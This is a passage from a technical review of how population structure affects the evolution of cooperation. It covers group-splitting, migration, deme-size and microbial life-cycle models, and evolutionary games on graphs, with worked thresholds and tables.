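Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak reached the same condition in 2006 with a model in which demes divide. Böttcher and Nagler (2016) describe the rules of that model and then change one of them in *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction*.

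1. The population consists of M groups, each with at most N members, who play the donation game within their group.
2. One individual reproduces, chosen from the whole population in proportion to fitness. Its offspring joins the same group.
3. If the group now has more than N members, a random member dies with probability 1 - q.
4. With probability q, the group splits instead. Its members divide at random between two new groups, and a randomly chosen group disappears, so there are still M groups.

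Only individuals reproduce in this model, but groups still compete because those with fitter members outgrow their size limit and split more often.

When q is small, a group usually becomes all one type long before it splits, so the two stages are the same as under rare migration. The first mutant has to take over its own group, where

rho_C/rho_D = exp(-w[b + c(N - 1)]).

A full group of cooperators then produces offspring, and therefore splits, exp(w(b - c)) times as often as a full group of defectors. A new group takes the place of a removed group without a contest, so the ratio of backward to forward steps is

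g = exp(-w(b - c)),

and the chance of spreading from one group to all M satisfies

Phi_C/Phi_D = exp(w(M - 1)(b - c)).

Multiplying the two ratios gives a cooperator the better chance if (M - 1)(b - c) exceeds b + c(N - 1). This is the caravan condition, so the threshold is again 1 + N/(M - 2). Pichugin and colleagues explain the agreement: a sufficiently long caravan in effect replaces the receiving deme with a copy of the sending one. When there are many large groups, M - 2 is close to M and the rule takes its best-known form,

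b/c > 1 + N/M.

The rule reflects a tradeoff between selection within groups and selection between them. A cooperator has to overcome the disadvantage inside a group once, and that disadvantage grows with N. Cooperators then have the advantage in each of M - 1 group replacements. For six groups of four, the approximate rule gives 1.67 and the more exact formula gives 2. The next table compares different ways of dividing 24 individuals into groups.

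| Arrangement | Threshold with pairs | Threshold with splitting or long caravans |
|---|---|---|
| 12 demes of 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 demes of 4 | 27 | 2 |
| 4 demes of 6 | none | 4 |
| 3 demes of 8 | none | 9 |
| 2 demes of 12 | none | none |

The columns match in the first row because a pair replaces everyone in a deme of two. With only two demes, cooperators gain b - c from the single replacement but lose b + c(N - 1) in the first contest, so no benefit is large enough for them to win. Biologists disagree over whether the splitting model shows group selection or kin selection, but the thresholds are the same either way.

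The benefit of cooperation also has to stay within the group. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) studies groups on a circle that play a game against their neighbouring groups, with the payoffs determining which groups divide. If every group played against every other, cooperation would fail even without selection inside groups, because the less cooperative group always earns more. Splitting favours cooperators in Traulsen and Nowak's model because members of a cooperative group help one another and not rival groups.

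### Adding lone migrants to the splitting model

Traulsen and Nowak also let offspring migrate. With probability λ, an offspring joins a randomly chosen group instead of its parent's. The ratio z = λ/q is the average number of migrants that a full group sends out per split.

Both routes start with a birth in a full group, so the fitness advantage of cooperative groups applies to each. Splitting replaces a group with certainty, but a migrant also has to win a contest. The ratio of backward to forward steps becomes

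g = exp(-w(b - c)) × (q + λ rho_D)/(q + λ rho_C).

Under weak selection, the second factor is about 1 + w[z/(N + z)][b + c(N - 1)]. Migrants therefore bring back a fraction z/(N + z) of the disadvantage that splitting removed. The head-to-head test now requires

b/c > 1 + (N/M + z)/(1 - 2/M - z/(NM)),

which for many large groups simplifies to

b/c > 1 + N/M + z.

One migrant per split raises the threshold by 1 in a large population and by more in a small one. With six groups of four, the threshold rises from 2 to 3.67. For these groups, it becomes infinite at 16 migrants per split, or N(M - 2) in general. With more migrants than that, a larger b makes cooperation harder, as it does when individuals migrate alone.

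Böttcher and Nagler changed the rule for which group disappears. In their version, the chance of removal is inversely proportional to the group's average fitness, which could represent war or famine. The fitness of a cooperative group now counts twice, once when it splits and once when it avoids removal, and without migration the condition becomes

2(M - 1)(b - c) > b + c(N - 1), or b/c > 1 + N/(2M - 3).

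The next table compares the two rules in six groups of four under weak selection.

| Migrants per split, z | Random removal | Removal by low fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 2.81 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 5.57 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 4.50 |

Böttcher and Nagler's simulations, with a splitting probability of one in a thousand and w = 0.1, agreed closely with their formula. The advantage over random removal shrinks as the number of groups grows, because a lone cooperative group among hundreds is very unlikely to be removed even at random.

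### Cooperators that emigrate more often

The forms of movement so far change how migrants enter a deme. Pichugin and colleagues also consider one that changes how many leave. Cooperators might, for instance, release a chemical signal that prompts newly produced individuals to leave the group. Let E be the ratio of a cooperator's chance of emigrating to a defector's, on top of the difference that fitness already makes. All migrants travel alone. Then ln(mu_C/mu_D) is w(b - c) + ln E, and the central condition becomes

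(M - 1) ln E > w[b + c(MN - 1)].

In the six-deme example the right side is 0.1 × 26 = 2.6, so E has to exceed exp(0.52) ≈ 1.68. Cooperators must therefore be more than about 68 percent more likely to emigrate than defectors. Multiplying this factor of 1.68 by 1.22, for their 22 percent higher fitness, gives the ratio of 2.05 found earlier for the total number of migrants.

A larger benefit b makes this condition harder to meet. The required E rises to 1.93 at b = 10 and to 2.36 at b = 20. In an example from Pichugin and colleagues with E ≈ 1.65 and six groups of four, cooperators win if b is between 1 and 2 and lose if it is higher.

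The gain and the harm from a larger b cancel in the later demes, leaving only the harm in the first, as happens when migrants leave in proportion to fitness alone. E does not depend on b, so it cannot offset that harm. A larger b does help with pairs if M exceeds N, and with long caravans or splitting if M exceeds 2, because those forms of movement shorten or remove the later contests.

The condition is easiest to meet when b is zero, and then E has to exceed only 1.58. A type that paid the cost c, helped nobody and emigrated 1.6 times as often as its rivals would take over more readily than they would. Cooperation therefore spreads here only because cooperators also emigrate more often.

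### Leaving according to the company

Emigration can also depend on who else lives in the deme. Kroumi (2025), in *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, lets cooperators leave more often when they live among defectors. His population has many large demes. Individuals meet in groups of n, drawn from their own deme, and a contribution of cost c produces goods worth b that all n members share equally, including the contributor. Defectors emigrate at a constant base rate. A cooperator's rate has an additional term proportional to

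α(1 - y)^γ,

where y is the share of cooperators in its deme, α sets the size of the response and γ sets its shape. When γ is small, a few defectors are enough to make cooperators leave. When γ is large, cooperators leave in numbers only if defectors are very common.

For a low base rate and weak selection, Kroumi finds that a single cooperator does better than a neutral mutant if

b/n - c + α(2 - γ)/[3γ(γ + 1)] > 0.

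Without the last term, the condition reduces to b/c > n, meaning that a contributor must get back more than it gives up. The last term is positive when γ is below 2 and negative when γ is above 2. For groups of four with α = c, the threshold for b/c is as follows.

| γ | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| Very large | 4 |

Kroumi attributes the gain to sensitive cooperators escaping from defectors early and gathering together, but his equation for the change in the cooperators' overall share, x, points to a different source. An offspring that stays at home replaces a random member of its own deme, who is a cooperator with probability y. One that leaves replaces a random member of the whole population, who is a cooperator with probability x. When a cooperator's offspring leaves instead of staying, the expected number of cooperators therefore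 changes by y - x, which is positive if its home deme has more cooperators than average and negative if it has fewer. Cooperators with a large γ leave mainly from demes full of defectors, where an offspring that stayed would probably have replaced a defector. Cooperators with a small γ also leave demes in which they are the majority, and the gain comes from those departures.

As with E, the migration term contains neither b nor c. In the table's example, the threshold reaches zero when γ is about 0.39, so a more sensitive type would do better than neutral even if its contributions were worthless. If the contributor receives no share of its own gift, as in the donation game, the term b/n disappears and b has no effect. In that case, cooperators would need α to exceed 6c at γ = 1.

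This mechanism acts while a deme is mixed, since in an all-cooperator deme y is 1 and the additional term is zero. It therefore does not affect the central condition, in which migrants leave only uniform demes. A rule that depends on a deme's composition changes that condition only if it makes emigration differ between all-cooperator and all-defector demes.

In *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*, Prigent and Mullon let such a rule evolve. Their population has many groups of N adults, who may each contribute to a common good that the whole group shares. Adults that receive more have more offspring. Offspring leave with a probability that depends on how many adults contributed, some die on the way, and the survivors compete for places in the groups where they settle. The tendency to contribute and the probability of leaving for each number of contributors evolve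 together.

Cooperation can spread when rare if offspring are more likely to leave a group with one cooperator than a group with none, even though the group with a cooperator is a better place to live. The extra offspring of a cooperative group are often relatives, and if they all stay, they mostly compete with one another for the same N places. Those that leave can have descendants elsewhere. In one calculation with groups of four, a contribution took 0.3 from its giver and gave 0.25 to each adult in the group. Cooperation spread through a population of defectors to everyone when the probability of leaving rose from 0.5 with one cooperator to 0.9 with four, but it would have died out if that probability had been the same in every group.

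When selection settled on an intermediate level of cooperation, groups evolved to keep the same number of offspring at home whatever their composition, so the entire surplus from cooperation left the group. In the terms of the central condition, this raises mu_C/mu_D well above the ratio of the two groups' fitnesses, rather than equal to it as when lone migrants leave only in proportion to fitness. But the condition does not apply to Prigent and Mullon's groups, because their offspring leave too often for the groups to become uniform between arrivals.

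In simulations with 125 groups, the outcome depended strongly on mortality during dispersal. The population kept defecting when 5 percent of dispersers died. When 85 percent died, it switched back and forth between defection and cooperation but spent more time cooperating. At that death rate, dispersal is so rare that relatives compete severely at home, and relieving that competition brings a larger benefit. The dispersal rule can also evolve in a way that harms cooperation, because defectors can invade a population of cooperators if offspring leave more often when one defector is present than when there is none.

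Direct evidence that animals respond to the amount of help in their group is limited. Prigent and Mullon cite meerkats, whose helpers increase group size and whose subordinates are more likely to leave larger groups. Cooperation could therefore increase emigration indirectly.

### Hostility to arrivals

Residents may also attack newcomers. *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration* (Das Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2023) models the ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, which has no queens. Small workers reproduce and do the colony's work, while larger ants only reproduce. A colony overrun by large ants eventually collapses. About one in a hundred of the large ants, which correspond to defectors, migrate each generation, compared with about one in 100,000 of the workers. Colonies kill many of the ants that arrive from elsewhere.

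The model follows two colonies that can grow, shrink or die out, with no random drift. Residents kill a fraction h of all arrivals, whatever their type. When the two colonies have the same composition, the share of cooperators, x, changes at the rate

x(1 - x)[f_C - f_D + h(m_D - m_C)],

where f_C and f_D are the payoffs and m_C and m_D are the rates at which individual cooperators and defectors emigrate. The last term acts as a tax on travel, which defectors pay more often. If the two types migrate equally, the term is zero, and Das Bairagya and Chakraborty show that no amount of hostility can then save the colonies. In the donation game in large colonies, f_C - f_D is -c, so cooperators gain ground if h(m_D - m_C) is greater than c. As with Kroumi's migration term, the benefit b does not affect this comparison.

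With payoffs chosen to match the ants, an all-defector state on the brink of extinction becomes unstable if h(m_D - m_C) exceeds 0.01, so at h = 0.5 defectors must migrate at a rate more than 0.02 higher than cooperators. Colonies that differ in composition can survive at lower rates than that. They can also persist without hostility if they start out different enough, but only if defectors migrate far more than the real ants do.

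These ants are more hostile to neighbouring colonies than to distant ones. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty compared this pattern with its reverse in a ring of five colonies, where one arrival in ten came from far away. Killing 75 percent of neighbours and 50 percent of distant ants prevented extinction at lower defector migration rates than the reverse did. Because most arrivals are neighbours, the first pattern kills 72.5 percent of all arrivals and the second 52.5 percent. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence for the benefit of killing more arrivals overall than for the benefit of targeting neighbours.

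The ants' migration does not fit the rare-migration regime. A colony of 10,000 with a substantial share of defectors loses dozens of them in each generation, which is enough to change its composition. In the rare-migration regime, emigrants are too few to deplete their home deme, and a defector deme that sends out more migrants has more chances to take over other demes. Defectors' greater tendency to migrate, which helps cooperators in the ant model, would therefore hurt them under rare migration.

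If every deme kills the same fraction of arrivals, successful migration falls by the same factor for both types, and that factor cancels from mu_C/mu_D. Hostility then delays the outcome without changing the fixation probabilities. It can help cooperators only if their demes are more hostile than defector demes. In the six-deme example, with migrants leaving in proportion to fitness and defector demes admitting everyone, cooperators would pass the head-to-head test if their demes killed more than 41 percent of arrivals. Like the extra emigration required, this fraction rises with b, because each defector that gets in gains more from the cooperators it meets.

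## What if cooperative demes grow larger?

The results so far assume that every deme holds N individuals, whether they cooperate or defect. But cooperation may let a deme support more individuals, as when siderophores make more iron available to a bacterial colony. If all-cooperator demes are larger than all-defector demes, they send out more migrants even when every individual migrates at the same rate. A lone defector entering a cooperator deme also has more residents to displace. Together, these effects can let cooperators prevail over defectors in the donation game, even though migrants travel alone.

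### Larger demes send more migrants

Let N_C be the size of an all-cooperator deme and N_D the size of an all-defector deme. If individuals of both types migrate at the same rate, mu_C/mu_D = N_C/N_D. The ratio of forward to backward steps, 1/g, is then

1/g = (N_C rho_C)/(N_D rho_D),

where rho_C now refers to a cooperator entering a deme of N_D defectors, and rho_D to a defector entering a deme of N_C cooperators.

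A deme changes size when one type replaces the other, so the fixed-size formulas for rho_C and rho_D do not strictly apply. Marrec and colleagues keep the receiving deme at its residents' size until one type has taken over. This approximation worked well for a mutant 10 percent fitter than the residents, but such a mutant changes the deme's size by only about 1 percent. The approximation is much cruder when the size doubles, so the numbers below are rough.

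Suppose each of six demes holds either four defectors or eight cooperators, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1 as before.

1. A cooperator entering a deme of four defectors faces a payoff gap of 2 and takes over with probability 0.181, as in the six-deme example.
2. A defector entering a deme of eight cooperators has a smaller lead, 1 + 3/7 ≈ 1.43, and more residents to displace. It takes over with probability 0.195, compared with 0.329 in a deme of four.
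3. Cooperator demes send out twice as many migrants, so 1/g = 2 × 0.181/0.195 ≈ 1.85.

Each step between demes therefore favours cooperators by about 1.85 to 1. Doubling the number of migrants without changing the contests would give only 1.10 to 1, and the larger deme without the extra migrants would give 0.92 to 1. In the central condition, the left side is 5 × ln 2 ≈ 3.47 and the right side is 6 × ln(0.195/0.181) ≈ 0.47, so cooperators easily pass the head-to-head test.

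In the next table, the size of the cooperator demes varies while defector demes stay at four. A neutral mutant would take over a population of 24 defectors with probability 0.042.

| Cooperators per deme | Forward steps per backward step | One cooperator's chance | One defector's chance | Neutral chance among cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.0042 | 0.153 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.017 | 0.071 | 0.033 |
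| 6 | 1.13 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 1.48 | 0.064 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.085 | 0.0043 | 0.021 |

With six cooperators per deme, a mutant cooperator is more likely to take over than a mutant defector, yet the cooperator does slightly worse than a neutral mutant and the defector slightly better. Comparing the two directly assumes that both types of mutant are equally common. But if every individual is equally likely to mutate, 36 cooperators produce one and a half times as many mutants as 24 defectors, and the population would then spend slightly more time as defectors. With seven or eight cooperators per deme, cooperators win by either measure.

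### Selection reversed by chance

Modelling births, deaths and the shared resource directly avoids the fixed-size approximation. *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (Constable, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) does this for microbes that release a substance which speeds up everyone's reproduction. The substance decays over time but is not consumed by use, and individuals die only from crowding. Producers reproduce slightly more slowly than non-producers, but a population of producers is larger than a population of non-producers. Without chance effects, non-producers always take over.

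In a finite population, chance births and deaths (demographic noise) change the comparison. When producing costs nothing, a lone producer takes over a deme of non-producers with probability 1/N_D, and a lone non-producer takes over a deme of producers with probability 1/N_C. The producer's chance is higher because it has fewer residents to replace. A small cost reduces this advantage without removing it. The condition that Constable and colleagues derive for a single well-mixed deme simplifies to

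cost < ln(N_C/N_D)/N_D,

where the cost is the fraction by which producing slows reproduction. If a place supports 100 non-producers or 200 producers, the cost has to be below 0.7 percent. With 1,000 and 2,000 individuals, it has to be below 0.07 percent.

The size of this advantage depends on how mutants arise. If each individual is equally likely to mutate, a deme of 200 producers generates twice as many mutants as a deme of 100 non-producers, which exactly cancels the producers' advantage when production has no cost. In a single deme, "reversed selection" therefore means that one producer has a better chance of fixation than one non-producer, but still does no better than a neutral mutant.

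Subdivision makes the advantage more robust. Under rare migration, with a shared substance that stays in its deme, the size ratio counts twice, because larger demes both send out more migrants and are harder to take over. With many demes, the highest fitness cost at which producers keep their advantage is therefore twice as high as in one deme, or 1.4 percent in the example with 100 and 200 individuals. Below that cost, producers that have taken over one deme have a substantial chance of taking over the rest, however many there are, while the chance for non-producers falls towards zero as the number of demes grows. Non-producer mutants arise more often because producer demes are larger, but not often enough to make up for this.

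Constable and colleagues checked this result by simulating 16 demes on a grid, and the simulations agreed with their theory at very low migration rates. Using rates estimated for yeast, in which producers release an enzyme that breaks down sucrose, they still found that selection could favour producers. The effect weakened as migration or diffusion of the substance increased, and disappeared when either was too high. Migration mixes the demes, and diffusion gives non-producers elsewhere a share of the benefit.

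The producers' advantage can also look deterministic across many demes. In a simulation of 10,000 demes that each started with one producer and one non-producer, the producers' overall share rose steadily because chance events in individual demes averaged out. Without noise, the same model ended with only non-producers.

More production is not always better. If its cost rises faster than the output, an intermediate rate can beat both non-producers and heavier producers.

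### Simpson's paradox

Many microbes disperse while their groups are still mixed, unlike migrants in the rare-migration regime. The proportion of cooperators can then fall in every group and still rise in the whole population, because groups with more cooperators grow more and contribute more to the total. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

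Powers, Heys and Watson (2012), in *How to Measure Group Selection in Real-world Populations*, illustrate it with two hypothetical groups.

| | Cooperators before | Defectors before | Cooperators' share before | Cooperators after | Defectors after | Cooperators' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 4 | 33% | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Group B | 4 | 2 | 67% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 50% | 20 | 19 | 51% |

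In each group, the defectors multiply by a larger factor than the cooperators. But group B grows from 6 to 26 and group A only from 6 to 13, so two thirds of the final population come from the more cooperative group. The simple average of the cooperators' shares in the two groups falls from 50 to about 46 percent. Experimenters have observed the same effect in engineered *E. coli*.

The gain is usually temporary. If the groups stay separate, defectors keep gaining within each one, and once both groups reach their maximum size, group B can no longer offset this by growing faster. Cooperators can gain repeatedly only if new groups that differ in composition keep forming.

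### Founding, growing and mixing again

Many microbes repeatedly form new groups. A few cells found a colony, the colony grows, and its cells disperse to found others. Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2015) model this cycle in *The Emergence of Cooperation from a Single Mutant during Microbial Life-Cycles*.

1. A well-mixed population divides at random into groups. The number of founders varies from group to group around an average n.
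2. Each group grows separately for a time T. A defector reproduces at rate 1 + px, where x is the cooperators' share of the group and p is the strength of the benefit. A cooperator reproduces at that rate times 1 - s, where s is the cost. The death rate rises with the size of the group.
3. All groups merge, and the cycle starts again.

With p = 10 and s = 0.1, the values Melbinger and colleagues use in most of their simulations, an all-cooperator group eventually grows to 9.9 times the size of an all-defector group. They distinguish two mechanisms that can favour cooperators.

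In the *group-fixation mechanism*, some groups start with cooperators only. If the groups grow for a long time, defectors take over nearly every mixed group, so only these pure groups still contain cooperators at the end. But each of them contributes 9.9 times as many individuals to the next round as a defector group does. Whether that is enough depends on how many groups are pure. If cooperators make up a share x of the founders, the share of pure groups is

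(exp(nx) - 1)/(exp(n) - 1),

which falls steeply as n rises. The next table gives the share of the population that cooperators need before their share starts to grow, calculated from this formula.

| Average founders per group | Share cooperators need |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | none; they increase even when very rare |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 6 | 78% |

This mechanism resembles the rare-migration model with larger cooperator demes, since groups made up of a single type compete through the number of individuals they send out. Unlike in that model, cooperators gain a group when they happen to found it without defectors, and do not have to win a contest against residents.

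The *group-growth mechanism* does not need pure groups. Random founding makes some groups more cooperative than others, and these grow faster from the start. At the beginning of a cycle, the cooperators' overall share rises if

p/n > s(1 + px).

The left side is the gain from differences between groups, which are larger when there are fewer founders. The right side is the cooperators' loss within groups. With p = 10 and s = 0.1, cooperators gain at first with up to almost 100 founders per group if they are very rare, and with up to 16 if they make up half the population. The advantage disappears once growth slows, so the groups have to merge before then for cooperators to benefit.

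Group growth works best when cooperators are rare, so it tends to produce a stable mixture of the two types. Group fixation works better when cooperators are common, so with more than about 3.6 founders per group it produces a threshold, below which cooperators die out and above which they take over. In the simulations, with time measured in units of the baseline growth time, cooperators took over with four founders and T = 1.5, the two types coexisted with six founders and T = 1.8, and there was a threshold with five founders and T = 20.

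A single cooperator also has to survive the first few rounds. If groups grow for a long time, it survives the first round only if it founds its group alone, which happens with probability exp(-n), or 0.7 percent with five founders and 5 percent with three. Even then, with five founders, its descendants would normally decline because they are far below the 61 percent threshold. Shorter growth periods help because a cooperator in a mixed group can leave descendants too. In one simulation with 200 groups, five founders and T = 4, the cooperators became established and their share rose and fell in each cycle; in another, they died out at the fifth merger. Melbinger and colleagues found that survival remained fairly likely at costs of up to 20 percent, and when T varied randomly.

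In *Evolutionary and Population Dynamics*, Cremer, Melbinger and Frey (2011) found that how long an increase lasts also depends on whether microbes die or stop reproducing when resources run out, and that the increase can be permanent. If all cells become dormant, the composition of each group stops changing, so defectors cannot erase the cooperators' gain.

Cooperative groups can lose their growth advantage sooner if the substance they produce accumulates. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues, 2019) reviews a model of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* in which cells grow faster as a siderophore builds up, until iron no longer limits growth. Groups with few producers reach that point later and then catch up. The producers' overall share therefore rises and then falls, and its peak is lower if the molecule accumulates quickly or takes more resources to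 make.

### When the environment changes deme sizes

Deme sizes can also change for reasons unrelated to cooperation. In *Fixation and extinction in time-fluctuating spatially structured metapopulations*, Asker, Swailem and colleagues (2025) study demes whose carrying capacities switch randomly, all at once, between a high and a low value. The demes form a fully linked graph, a ring or a wrapped grid, all of which are circulations, and migration is slow. One deme starts full of mutants with a small constant advantage.

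As before, the mutants' chance of fixation does not depend on the migration rate m while the carrying capacity K stays constant. When K switches, m matters because selection is stronger in large demes, so the outcome depends on how many migrants move before K changes. The chance of fixation can also rise and then fall as switching becomes faster.

Small demes may die out. Asker and colleagues estimate that an isolated deme survives for about exp(K)/K generations, so it sends out an average of about m × exp(K) migrants in its lifetime. If this number is below 1, demes die out faster than migrants can refill them, and the whole population soon disappears. If it is much larger than 1, extinctions have little effect. At m = 1/10,000, the number is 0.1 for K = 7, 2.2 for K = 10 and 330 for K = 15. At K = 10, only about 55 percent of the demes in a fully linked population would be occupied at any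 time. Demes in the six-deme example cannot die out because the Moran process replaces every death with a birth.

Their mutants do not play a game, and every deme has the same carrying capacity whichever type lives there. A related model in *Slow spatial migration can help eradicate cooperative antimicrobial resistance in time-varying environments* (Hernández-Navarro, Distefano and colleagues, 2025) does include cooperation. Resistant bacteria produce an enzyme that breaks down a drug, but making it slows their own growth. Once a deme contains enough resistant bacteria, the drug becomes harmless to all the bacteria there, and sensitive bacteria grow faster than resistant ones. If there are too few, the resistant bacteria grow faster. In a constant environment, both types therefore tend to persist, and migration helps resistance.

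In a changing environment, a sudden drop in carrying capacity can wipe out the resistant minority in a deme by chance. This happens most readily when the environment changes about as fast as the composition of the demes. Migration can bring resistant cells back, but simulations on a grid of 400 demes showed that slow migration can clear resistance faster and more reliably than no migration. A likely reason is that some isolated demes end up with only resistant cells, and no later drop can make these demes sensitive. A few sensitive migrants can enter such a deme, multiply under the protection of the resistant cells and reduce them to a minority again.

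### Unequal demes on graphs

The approximation for demes of four and eight gives the same result, 1.85 to 1, on any circulation graph. On a star, the formulas of Marrec and colleagues, with the new value of g, predict that amplification helps cooperators, whereas in the earlier result it hurt them.

| Six demes, 4 defectors or 8 cooperators each | One cooperator's chance |
|---|---|
| Star that suppresses selection (α = 1/4) | 0.059 |
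| Any circulation graph | 0.085 |
| Star that amplifies selection (α = 4) | 0.101 |
| Neutral mutant | 0.042 |

Selection between demes now favours cooperators, so a structure that strengthens this selection helps them. This prediction relies on the fixed-size approximation and needs testing in simulations where demes grow and shrink during contests. Moawad and colleagues leave for future work the question of how graph structure affects demes whose size depends on their composition.

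Demes may also differ in size for reasons other than their occupants, such as the space available. These differences do not help cooperators by themselves. If deme i always holds N_i individuals, a cooperator's chance of taking it over is below 1/N_i and a defector's is above it, so the coupling argument still applies. But size differences do change how links affect selection, as in Yagoobi and Traulsen's two unequal patches. Marrec and colleagues solved the case of two demes, one four times as large as the other, for mutants of constant fitness. Selection acts almost as in a well-mixed population if individuals in the small deme migrate four times as often, which balances the two flows. Abbara and Bitbol calculated fixation probabilities for a star whose demes have different average sizes, again for constant fitness. When both location and composition affect deme size, a cooperative deme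 in a favourable place could matter far more than one elsewhere, but there is no comparable general formula for cooperators in this case.

Frequent migration also changes deme sizes. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in finite network-structured populations with migration* shows this for a star on which individuals move independently of births and deaths. Higher migration crowds the central site, so mutants are more likely to arise there, where they face more competition, and their chance of fixation falls. The mutants in that model differ from residents only in their birth rate. It remains an open question whether cooperators could make up for the crowding by raising the number of individuals the centre can support.

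## Why can cooperation win when each node holds one individual?

Cooperators in the donation game lose on every pattern of links between demes if migrants leave at fixed rates. On graphs with one individual at each node, they can win because payoffs affect who spreads along the links, but this depends on the update rule. If a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap (dB), cooperators can win when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds roughly the number of neighbours. If a parent reproduces first and its offspring replaces a neighbour (Bd), cooperators never win on graphs where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

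Evolutionary graph theory is the study of populations in which each node of a graph holds one individual. Individuals joined by a link play the game with each other, and the offspring of one can replace the other. Let n be the number of nodes. On a *regular* graph, every node has the same number of neighbours, k. A well-mixed group is the special case in which everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, so k = n - 1. Like the Moran process, the dB rule can also describe learning, where a random individual reconsiders its strategy and copies a neighbour chosen in proportion to fitness.

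### A cluster of cooperators on a ring

The simplest case is a ring, or cycle, where each individual has two neighbours. The descendants of one cooperator always form a single unbroken cluster, so the cluster can grow or shrink only at its two ends. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) used this to calculate fixation probabilities exactly in *Evolutionary games on cycles*.

The table shows the average payoffs near an edge of a cluster that is neither very small nor close to filling the ring.

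| Position | Neighbours | Payoff | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one place inside | Two cooperators | b - c | 2 |
| Cooperator at the edge | One of each | b/2 - c | 0.5 |
| Defector at the edge | One of each | b/2 | 1.5 |
| Defector one place outside | Two defectors | 0 | 0 |

Under Bd, the boundary between cooperators and defectors moves when one of the two individuals beside it reproduces and its offspring replaces the other. Both have one cooperating neighbour, so b cancels and the cooperator earns c less than the defector. The boundary therefore tends to move against the cooperators, however large b is.

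Under dB, the edge moves in two ways.

1. The defector at the edge dies. The cooperator at the edge and the defector one place outside compete for the gap, with payoffs of 0.5 and 0. With exponential fitness and w = 0.1, the cooperator wins with probability 0.5125.
2. The cooperator at the edge dies. The defector at the edge and the cooperator one place inside compete for the gap, with payoffs of 1.5 and 2. The defector wins with probability 0.4875.

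The two deaths are equally likely, so the cluster gains members 0.5125/0.4875 ≈ 1.05 times as often as it loses them. The general ratio is exp(w(b/2 - c)), which is above 1 if b exceeds 2c. Each of the two cooperators nearest the edge competes with a defector two places away for the place between them, and over that distance the cooperator's better neighbourhood can outweigh its cost. A cooperator never competes with a defector right beside it, because there is no place between them to fill.

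The balance is less favourable to cooperators when their cluster is very small or nearly fills the ring, because a lone cooperator has no cooperating neighbour and a lone defector has two. The next table gives the logarithm of the ratio of gains to losses, divided by w, under weak selection.

| Cooperators in the cluster | Under Bd | Under dB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -(c + b/2) | -c/2 |
| 2 | -c | b/4 - c |
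| 3 to n - 3 | -c | b/2 - c |
| n - 2 | -c | b/4 - c |
| n - 1 | -(c + b/2) | -c/2 |

Adding up a column gives the logarithm of rho_C/rho_D for the whole ring, divided by w. Under Bd the sum is -[b + c(n - 1)], exactly the value for a single well-mixed deme of n individuals. Under dB it is

(n - 4)b/2 - (n - 2)c,

which is positive if

b/c > 2 + 4/(n - 4).

The ring must have more than four nodes. When the condition holds, cooperators pass both the neutral test and the head-to-head test. For 24 individuals the threshold for b/c is 2.2, so b = 3 and c = 1 are enough. With w = 0.1, the exact fixation probabilities are as follows.

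| Ring of 24 individuals | One cooperator's chance | One defector's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bd | 0.0089 | 0.120 |
| dB | 0.059 | 0.027 |
| Neutral mutant | 0.042 | 0.042 |

Ohtsuki and Nowak also studied imitation, in which an individual reconsidering its strategy either keeps it or copies one of its two neighbours, with probabilities proportional to fitness. The competition therefore again includes a cooperator and a defector who are next to each other, and the threshold rises to 4 + 18/(n - 6), or 5 for a ring of 24.

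Cooperators' advantage depends on individuals playing with their neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak considered a ring where offspring still replace neighbours but everyone plays with the whole population. The three update rules then give the same condition under weak selection, and cooperators in the donation game do not meet it. A cooperator's donation has to reach individuals who are likely to be cooperators too.

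### Where the benefit goes

Grafen (2007), in *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*, explains the thresholds by tracing the births that each act of help causes. Suppose a cooperator on a long ring under dB helps its left-hand neighbour. The help matters only when that neighbour competes to fill a vacancy, which can open on either side of the neighbour.

- If the cooperator itself dies, the competitor for its place is its right-hand neighbour, who has received the same help. The two gifts cancel.
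- If the individual two places to the left dies, the competitor is the individual three places to the left, who has received nothing from the cooperator. Here the help makes a difference.

Only half of the benefit therefore has any effect, which is why b has to exceed 2c.

Under Bd, a neighbour who earns b more has more offspring. Half of them replace the cooperator who gave the help, and half replace the individual on the neighbour's other side. On a long ring, the chance that two individuals share a type falls steadily with distance, so the neighbour is as similar to the cooperator as the two replaced individuals are on average. The help therefore neither promotes nor hinders the spread of cooperation, but the cooperator still bears its cost.

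### The rule b/c > k

On most graphs, a cluster can break into pieces and take on a huge number of shapes, so an exact calculation of this kind fails. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that under dB, selection favours cooperators on large regular graphs if

b/c > k.

They used the pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share a type but ignores correlations among larger sets of individuals. Let q_CC be the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator is a cooperator, and q_CD the chance that a given neighbour of a defector is a cooperator. Under weak selection, q_CC and q_CD settle much faster than the overall share of cooperators changes, reaching values at which gains and losses of cooperator pairs balance.

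1. When a cooperator's offspring replaces a defector, the newcomer has its parent as one cooperating neighbour, and on average (k - 1)q_CD others. The population gains 1 + (k - 1)q_CD cooperator pairs.
2. When a defector's offspring replaces a cooperator, one neighbour of the vacated node is the defecting parent. On average (k - 1)q_CC of the other neighbours are cooperators, so the population loses that many pairs.
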